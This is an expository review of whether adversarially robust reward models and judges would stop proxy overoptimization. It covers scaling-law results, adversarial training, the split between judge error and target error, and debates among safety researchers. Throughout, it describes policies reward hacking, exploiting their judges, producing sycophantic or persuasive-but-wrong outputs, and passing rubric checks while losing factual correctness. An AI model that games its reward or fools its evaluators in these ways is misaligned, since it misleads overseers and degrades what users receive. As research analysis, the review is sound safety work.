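# Whether adversarially robust reward models and judges would prevent proxy overoptimization

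## How optimizing against a learned judge goes wrong

AI developers often want outputs with qualities that no simple program can check, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. They commonly train a second model to score outputs, then either train the first model to get high scores or keep only its high-scoring outputs. Any model or procedure that does this scoring is a judge. The most widely used kind is the reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. At first, the score and the real quality of the outputs tend to rise together. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking, and usually treat it as a case of Goodhart's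 law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Researchers disagree about why optimizing against a learned judge goes wrong, and so about how to fix it. Neural networks are easy to fool with deliberately chosen inputs, and some researchers expect that making judges robust to such inputs will solve the problem. Others reply that a judge that cannot be fooled may still measure the wrong thing, or that training should not rely on a robust judge in the first place.

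### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with pairs. A language model writes two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%. The network learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

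loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contracted labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%. On ordinary outputs, then, a reward model predicts a person's choice about as well as another person would, but problems arise when an optimizer searches for outputs with high scores.

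The simplest way of looking is best-of-n sampling: draw n outputs from the model, score them all, keep the highest. Nothing about the model changes, and n sets the pressure. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy, written π. The usual objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before training. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs y that π produces, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy writes text that the starting model would rarely have written. The weight λ sets the price of moving away. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used such a penalty, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for it: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs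 close to those the reward model saw in training.

The exact solution to this objective makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). So if the reward model scores one output 3λ too high, that output gets about twenty times the weight it should have relative to the others.

The summarization project also found overoptimization using human judgments. The team trained policies against an early version of its reward model, with penalties of varying strength, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

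### Measuring the decline

Human labels cost too much to map this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. This scoring cost almost nothing.

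Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the rate of early improvement and β the strength of the later decline. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the maximum gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, before the n = 60,000 experiment was run, so it predicted that result rather than being fitted to it. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the origin, where, as the paper notes, its slope is infinite.

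Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size and only β fell as size increased, so a larger reward model left the early gains about the same and delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β as greater robustness of the reward model, which makes their result early quantitative support for the robustness view. But any β above zero still means an eventual decline.

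Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and beyond that more data helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early, though this may depend on training settings. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods.

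### What later work has revised

The rise and fall has held up. The exact formulas look more like good local descriptions than laws.

For the horizontal axis of their best-of-n curves, Gao and colleagues computed the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For a model that can give just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly right when the n samples are almost certain to differ, which is normal for long text, so the original curves probably need little correction.

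The logarithm in the reinforcement learning curve is also less important than it looked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model, and used win rates according to GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula with the logarithm fitted the results, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. More importantly, the gold score still rose and then fell even without a separate reward model, and with loose constraints it peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

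Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple examined the square root itself in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They proved that the largest possible reward gain for a given penalty λ is exactly λ times the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In their tests, best-of-n came close to this limit and standard reinforcement learning fell well short. Some of the gap that Gao and colleagues saw between the two methods may therefore come from inefficient training and have little to do with the judge.

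In the 2022 results, the least regular pattern was how the peak depends on data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit closely, although plain log M did about as well for the smallest proxies. If the formula is right, raising the peak by about 40% where data is the bottleneck requires squaring the number of comparisons. The upper bound in their theorem covers every way of using the comparisons, so training the judge more cleverly on the same data would not get around it. However, the proof relies on a severe simplification. It assumes that each response has an independent reward, so a comparison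 carries no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas reward models are meant to generalize to such responses.

Collecting fresh data during optimization helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add β · d · log k to the final gold score, up to some maximum k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of this kind in which overoptimization shrank from round to round and improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

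The newest study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), replaces the scalar reward model with a language model that writes its verdict. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold model on creative writing. Larger judges again worked better, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Accuracy was a less reliable predictor than size. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly trained policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one training run for a reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy was better for training policies than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference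 between them. Still, a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough to predict how reliable it will be once a policy optimizes against it.

### Fooling images and adversarial training

This failure also occurs in image recognition, where anyone can easily see the mistake. A classifier gives each image a confidence score for every class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried to maximize that score. In one method, they mutated images at random, kept any mutant that beat the current best for some class, and repeated this for thousands of generations. In another, gradient ascent, they computed how each pixel affects the confidence and adjusted all the pixels to increase it. Both methods produced pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

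Evolved images fooled a network trained on handwritten digits in fewer than 50 generations. A network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Evolved images that looked like static reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes, but a method that favours regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across all 1,000. Many of the patterned images contain part of the real object, such as the red stitching of a baseball without the ball, because an image needs only the features that distinguish a class to receive high confidence. This is closely analogous to a reward model that has learned to associate length with quality.

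Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and retraining. This failed completely for the digit network. After 15 rounds, evolution was still finding new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet network, a single round cut the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made by the same kind of generator into the new class. It had learned, at least in part, to detect the generator's style rather than to recognize the objects in the pictures.

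Fooling images are one kind of adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. The better-known kind starts from a correctly classified photograph and changes it so slightly that people notice nothing. Adversarial training means attacking the model to find such inputs and training it on them with the correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its standard form:

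min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss (how wrong the network is) and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, which takes small steps in whatever direction increases the loss and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Under their strongest attacks, the networks Mądry and colleagues trained this way stayed above 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and had 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These networks had to be considerably larger than networks that only need to be accurate on unaltered images.

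The formula is harder to apply to a judge for two reasons. First, it protects only against changes in S, here small changes to each pixel, whereas a policy can write any text. What robustness should mean for a judge is therefore contested. Second, the formula needs the label y. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so its label is already known, but when an attack on a reward model produces a strange new essay, someone has to judge how good it is.

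### Judge error and target error

That last difficulty points to a distinction that the word "overoptimization" hides. Let J be the judge's score for an output. Let H be the reference verdict, the score that the chosen human evaluators would give on careful inspection. Let V be the intended value, what the designers really want from the output. With all three on a common scale,

J − V = (J − H) + (H − V).

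The term J − H is judge error, and H − V is target error, also called misspecification. Judge error occurs, for example, when a chatbot's answer scores higher because it contains an odd string of words that any attentive reader would mark down. Target error occurs, for example, when careful evaluators without medical training approve an answer that gives a wrong drug dosage in fluent, assured prose. A judge that reproduces their verdict perfectly will approve the answer too, so the failure is entirely target error.

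Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest J, and J is the sum of V, judge error and target error, so an increase in any of the three makes an output more likely to be chosen. In the simplest case, the terms are independent and normally distributed, and each contributes to the winner's score in proportion to its variance. If the variances are equal, a third of the apparent gain is real, and removing judge error altogether would raise that share to a half.

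In this mild case, V never falls. The outcome can be worse when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model. Their proof concerns the total error, J − V, so it applies whichever part of the error the heavy tail comes from.

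Robustness research aims to reduce judge error. Adversarial training searches for outputs where J departs from the evaluators' verdict and uses that verdict to correct J. Even if this worked perfectly and made J = H, the target error, H − V, would stay the same. Reducing target error mainly requires better evaluators or better questions for them. The 2019 fine-tuning project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. In response, the 2020 project gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. These measures changed H without making the judge harder to fool. Some of the gap is harder to close. The InstructGPT paper notes that its labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user had wanted.

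The measurements above capture only judge error. In a gold-reward experiment, the gold model both supplies the training labels and defines success, so H and V are the same, target error is zero by construction, and the whole gap between proxy and gold is judge error. Such experiments are well suited to testing whether a more robust judge reduces judge error, but they cannot measure how much of the failure in real training comes from target error, even if robustness closes the gap entirely. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models may make similar mistakes, so the gap between proxy and gold could differ from the gap between a proxy and people.

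The creative-writing study shows that a gold score can miss flaws in a policy's outputs. Its gold model was trained on Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of held-out story pairs. In one of the runs where directly answering judges did better, 94% of the policy's outputs began with the same line when its gold score peaked. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare the best outputs from the two kinds of judge, those the gold model rated higher won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to even to confirm its ranking.

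## The view that the judge's adversarial vulnerability is the problem

Training a policy against a judge closely resembles an attacker's search for inputs that the judge scores wrongly, because training favors any high-scoring output, whether or not it deserves the score. Some researchers therefore think that overoptimization is largely judge error that training has found and amplified, and that it will continue until judges can withstand this kind of search.

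### Early versions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's first research agendas, already described a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function. The system may be a powerful agent that tries one strategy after another, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. The agenda suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the learning system claims are highly rewarding but that a person would label as bad. Generative adversarial networks work similarly, with one network producing fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that the agenda does not specify.

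The agenda lists six sources of reward hacking and discusses adversarial vulnerability under only one of them, rewards that depend on abstract concepts. Neural networks may have to learn these concepts, and a learned reward with pathologically high values along even one dimension may be open to hacking. The agenda recommends adversarial training here, but adds that resistance to adversarial inputs can address only a subset of reward hacking. It would not, for instance, stop a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess from closing its eyes.

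Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) warned that adversarial examples could give a learned reward function "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also lists adversarial inputs as a potential problem, but notes that an agent acting in an environment cannot feed its reward model any input it likes, because it must first bring about the situation the reward model observes. This partly protects the reward model. A language model's reward model has much less of this protection, since the text the language model writes is itself the input. The 2018 paper holds that better reward models could solve such problems in principle, but that uncertainty about whether they can in practice is possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

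*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) states the view most directly. If developers use one neural network to define what is valuable and train another to maximize that value, training rewards the second network for finding and exploiting any error in the first. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that systems that encode proxies must become more robust to optimizers, which they equated with becoming more adversarially robust. They also recommended that developers regularly test learned reward functions for loopholes. By adversarial robustness they meant more than resistance to invisible changes in an image. Malware, for example, can take any form that gets it past the detector. They treated the difficulty of specifying human values as a separate problem, so they did not claim that robust proxies would be enough.

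### FAR.AI's argument

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, worked the view out at greater length in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay is about "helpers", the models that developers use to train or check a main model, which is the one that will act in the world. A judge is one kind of helper. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most alignment methods depend on helpers.
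2. When developers train the main model to get a high score from a helper, training rewards whatever exploits the helper's mistakes.
3. Moderately resourced attackers can exploit all current machine learning systems that do anything non-trivial.
4. So these methods will fail unless helpers become robust or the methods learn to tolerate vulnerable ones.

The evidence that current systems are exploitable came mostly from image classifiers. Researchers described adversarial examples in 2013, and nearly a decade of work on defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. One of the best-defended ImageNet classifiers of 2022 could guarantee a correct answer on 77.8% of images against very small changes. For changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. The best undefended classifier scored 91.0% on unaltered images. FAR.AI knew of no system solving a non-trivial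 problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Greater capability did not guarantee safety either. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reported a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs.

FAR.AI then rated several families of methods by the main model's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. Ability depends on computing power and on knowledge of the helper, which can range from a rough idea of its tests to full access to its weights. Incentive depends mainly on whether the helper's output is a training signal. Exploitation does not require intent, because the "adversary" may be just the ordinary algorithm that adjusts the main model's weights.

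| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people supervise work too complex to judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with repeated amplification (a model answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result) | High | Low | Medium |
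| Auditing tools (they test or inspect a model without training it) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, and they seem to depend more on incentive than on ability. Reinforcement learning and imitation have the same rating for ability, but a model that learns by imitation only has to match its demonstrations. Its closest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting to them, which is fairly harmless. However, imitation levels off at around human performance. With amplification, the model could easily use knowledge of its own weaknesses to exploit its copies, but it has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. One bad answer could still spread through a whole tree of sub-questions.

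Auditing tools are safer because they provide no training signal. But developers can still put some optimization pressure on these tools by using the results to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings, much as researchers overfit to a test set by checking it too often. Scalable oversight gets the same rating as a plain reward model. It guards against outputs that trick the person, but not against outputs that trick both the person and the AI assistant.

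### Gibberish with a high score

The view is appealing partly because reward models make mistakes nobody would defend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that language models trained on human feedback frequently produce text that the reward model scores very highly and human raters score badly. FAR.AI cites an extreme case from the 2020 summarization project, in which a reward model gave high scores to gibberish, much as a classifier does with a fooling image. J is high and H is low because no evaluator wanted gibberish, so the failure is judge error, and recognizing it takes no theory of what people ultimately value.

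The diagnosis also gives researchers a lot to work with, since any attentive reader can label gibberish correctly and image researchers have spent years developing attacks and defences. FAR.AI hoped that treating reward hacking, fooled auditing tools and similar failures as one problem might lead to a common solution. But it also concluded that reward hacking is likely to be hard to solve, because a solution could probably be adapted to many other robustness problems that many researchers have tried and failed to solve.

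Gibberish may also be an unrepresentative failure. Human evaluators notice it because they would never approve it, but they miss outputs that win their approval without deserving it. A collection of known failures will therefore tend to overstate the share that comes from judge error.

People who hold this view disagree about how to solve the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues considered advances in robustness, together with better monitoring, key to solving it. FAR.AI was much less hopeful. It estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, and preferred methods that tolerate vulnerable helper models. The more hopeful view still guides some engineering work, such as Adv-RM, a 2025 method that attacks a reward model and retrains it on what the attack finds. Researchers can use such a method without believing that judge error is the whole problem.

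### Is it only a matter of more data?

Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed the argument in comments on both of FAR.AI's posts. In practice, developers can keep updating a reward model. When the policy finds an exploit, the resulting outputs appear in the next batch of comparisons. People rate them poorly, developers retrain the reward model, and the exploit no longer earns a high reward. The policy may then find another exploit, and the cycle repeats.

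On this account, a fragile reward model is just less sample-efficient, meaning that developers need more frequent human comparisons, and so more human data, to get a given result. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy is likely to produce, not about every possible input. Greenblatt thought sample efficiency was already adequate and seemed to improve with larger models, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it further. Greenblatt argued that if fragility causes a more serious problem, FAR.AI needed to say what it was.

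The objection holds only if people do not fall for the exploits themselves and no single bad output does irreparable harm, which a later correction could not undo. Greenblatt acknowledged both conditions.

In a reply under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI conceded that for ordinary training with repeated rounds of human feedback, the problem is equivalent to one of sample efficiency. He expected that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous.

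But Gleave thought the difference in how many corrections a judge needs could be enormous, perhaps exponential rather than linear. Suppose that 20 stylistic tricks can each fool a judge, alone or in any combination. A judge that generalizes well might need about 20 corrections, one per trick, while a judge that has to learn each combination separately would need 2²⁰ − 1, or more than a million. Gleave offered the exponential case as a possibility, without a derivation or measurement.

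The later theorem by Aouad and colleagues gives this fear some support because it implies that the number of comparisons must grow exponentially with the square of the attainable gain. However, its proof assumes no generalization, and Greenblatt and Gleave's disagreement is about how far corrections generalize. Retraining on newly found failures helped in simulations with reward models and in experiments with Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet network, but not with their digit network.

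Gleave also pointed out that retraining a reward model on a policy's exploits is a form of adversarial training, with the policy as the attacker. Deliberate adversarial training has left models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why doing it accidentally should work better. Greenblatt answered that the reward model only has to remain robust between one batch of human feedback and the next. Gleave agreed that this would be enough, but thought current reward models were not robust enough to last even that long.

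Greenblatt and Gleave also interpret the record of deployed models differently. Greenblatt took the commercial success of human feedback as evidence that its data costs were manageable. Gleave replied that GPT-4 and Claude were far better than models that merely imitate internet text, but that this was a low standard. Gleave argued that the method is finicky, so people mostly see the cases where it worked. On tasks where it works badly, Gleave expected economic pressure to lead developers to train on less reliable proxies.

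Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about whether a period of exploiting the judge does lasting damage to the policy. Greenblatt expected any such effect to be mostly innocuous. In the earlier of the two threads, Gleave leaned towards treating lasting damage as the central concern, because once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might remove it or might only make the policy better at fooling the training process. By the later thread, Gleave thought either outcome was possible and no longer considered the issue central.

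Gleave's strongest reply is that retraining depends on someone recognizing the exploit, so when an output is too complex for any evaluator to assess, there is no correction to learn from. Greenblatt had said that an argument similar to the one about human feedback would cover scalable oversight, which is meant for these cases. Gleave suggested that this might work by training the judge to answer "I don't know" to adversarial examples, as evaluators already have to do for many questions. The oversight procedure could then try to settle the unknown cases. Gleave thought this was plausibly a fair bit easier than full robustness, though researchers are still far from able to detect adversarial examples reliably.

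This reply supports the view that the judge's vulnerability is the problem more than it supports adversarial training, the usual remedy. If nobody can check a judge's verdicts, the judge has to be right without correction, so its vulnerability matters a great deal. But adversarial training needs a correct label for every exploit it finds, and people cannot supply those labels on these tasks. The judge's robustness on them must therefore generalize from easier cases or come from an oversight procedure that can produce trustworthy labels.

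## The view that a robust judge can still measure the wrong thing

Making a judge perfectly robust does not correct target error, and on this view target error is enough to cause overoptimization. If the evaluators' standard omits something the designers care about, training will sacrifice it whenever doing so raises the score.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from rewards that involve no learned judge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing agent that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. It also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. A hand-written formula computes exactly what its author wrote, so adversarial training would have nothing to correct.

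### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of several attributes of the world. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, up to the highest value the resources allow.

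Their example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that the robot always raises revenue and engagement equally:

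| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement are easy to increase while they are low. After the best point, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain, and utility ends up lower than it started. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models, but here the proxy is exactly right about revenue and engagement at every stage. If the evaluators also look only at those two attributes, judge error is zero throughout, and an adversarial search would find no output on which the judge and the evaluators disagree.

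Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two general results. The first is that if optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, which would increase the proxy further.

The second result gives the conditions for unlimited harm. First, for every level of utility, however low, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or worse. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This is because one of the states in each set has the highest proxy value, and from there the robot can still raise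 the proxy by trading away an omitted attribute, so full optimization has to leave the set. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to make these sets bounded.

A smaller example shows how much utility can be lost for a tiny gain in the measured attribute. Let a be a measured attribute and b an unmeasured one, with utility a + b and the constraint eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. Utility is highest at a = b = 0. The constraint keeps a below about 0.693. A robot that maximizes a can reach 0.690 by lowering b to −5. Lowering b further to −10 raises a by only about 0.003, to 0.693, and reduces utility by about five.

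Within the model, measuring *a* more accurately would not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are to hold the omitted attributes constant or to replace the proxy as circumstances change. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward at the start, but the designers would need to stop or switch once all four attributes are equal. One referee pointed out in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that knowing when to switch requires knowing the true utility function. The same referee noted that holding everything else constant can itself be undesirable. For example, a robot required to keep a growing tree at its present height would have to keep cutting it.

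### What an unhackable proxy would require

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe to optimize. Write P(π) for the expected proxy score of a policy π and V(π) for its expected intended value. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

P(π′) > P(π) but V(π′) < V(π).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in the score can ever make things worse.

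Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

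These safe cases disappear once the robot can clean a room with some probability, instead of always or never. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, a policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, has a proxy score of 0.6 and a true value of 0.6. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a lower proxy score, 0.5, but a higher true value, 1.5.

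Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the intended value does or if one of the two is constant. The reason is easiest to see for a language model answering a single prompt. The proxy P(π) and the intended value V(π) are then both averages over possible outputs, weighted by the model's probabilities. Unless the proxy is a rescaled version of the intended value or one of them is constant, some small shift of probability from certain outputs to others raises P(π) and lowers V(π).

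Considering only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not make useful unhackable proxies possible. Such proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a missing condition to this positive result, which fails when the policies differ along only a single line. It also recovered the negative result from a more general theorem.

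The negative result is the relevant one for language models, because their training adjusts probabilities continuously. Even a judge with J = H is hackable unless the evaluators' standard ranks all policies as the designers would. But the theorem applies whatever the source of the mismatch, so a judge with a little judge error is hackable too. It therefore shows that robustness is not sufficient, but not that target error matters more than judge error.

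### When human judgment is unreliable

An evaluator can reliably apply an incomplete standard. A more worrying possibility is that human judgment itself breaks down on unusual inputs. Some AI safety researchers argue that it probably does, for much the same reason that trained models do. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and their judgments may be confused or arbitrary far outside it. An AI that searches hard for what people like most could therefore find adversarial inputs to human values without intending any harm. Possible examples include entertainment far more addictive than anything available now, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

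A judge that faithfully reproduces its evaluators' judgments would also reward any persuasive mistakes they approve. Sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, is a milder version of the same failure. Robustness would still stop the policy from getting high scores with gibberish, but more of the remaining optimization would then favor outputs that fool people as well as the judge.

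One objection is that if human values define what is good, they cannot be wrong about it, so it is unclear what an adversarial input to them would be. The argument works only if V means something other than immediate approval, such as what people would endorse after enough reflection. An evaluator's verdict can then be mistaken, although nobody can easily check it against that standard.

A better objection is that people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange. Human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones people evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. However, reasoning and intuition can err in the same direction, and cults and conspiracy theories show that ordinary persuaders sometimes mislead people despite both. An optimizer could try many more variations than a human persuader, and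 it is much easier to measure whether a message has persuaded someone than whether it should have. The analogy with machine learning does not settle how well careful human judgment would hold up under that pressure, which is an empirical question.

### Is misspecification just judge error by another name?

A defender of robustness can reply that "misspecified" only means "wrong according to a better reference". Usage in the field encourages this reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts any failure to preserve the true objective's ranking as misspecification, which would include a reward model that scores gibberish highly. Misspecification can also become judge error. If the recommender's designers ask evaluators to consider well-being and diversity as well, the old proxy then has a large judge error, and training on the new verdicts could reduce it.

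The reply is right that the boundary depends on the choice of reference, but once a developer has chosen one, the two kinds of error still need different fixes. Adversarial training cannot reveal that the developer asked the evaluators the wrong question, so someone has to notice what the question left out before that error can be fixed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two repairs separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a second model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met. They compared a weak verifier with a strong one, using a panel of three frontier models as the reference. The strong verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and the weak one on 76% to 83%.

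A stronger verifier greatly reduced judge error. The share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong verifier.

The panel then compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, also without rubrics, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, and in a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to rewarding answers for containing something and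 less than 9% to checking correctness or penalizing unwanted content.

This is good evidence that a more accurate judge can leave a serious failure in place, because the same models judged the same answers and only the standard changed. The experiment also considerably supports the robustness view, since replacing the weak verifier with the strong one cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The researchers trained only one model per configuration, and their judges of overall quality were language models, which may have flaws of their own.

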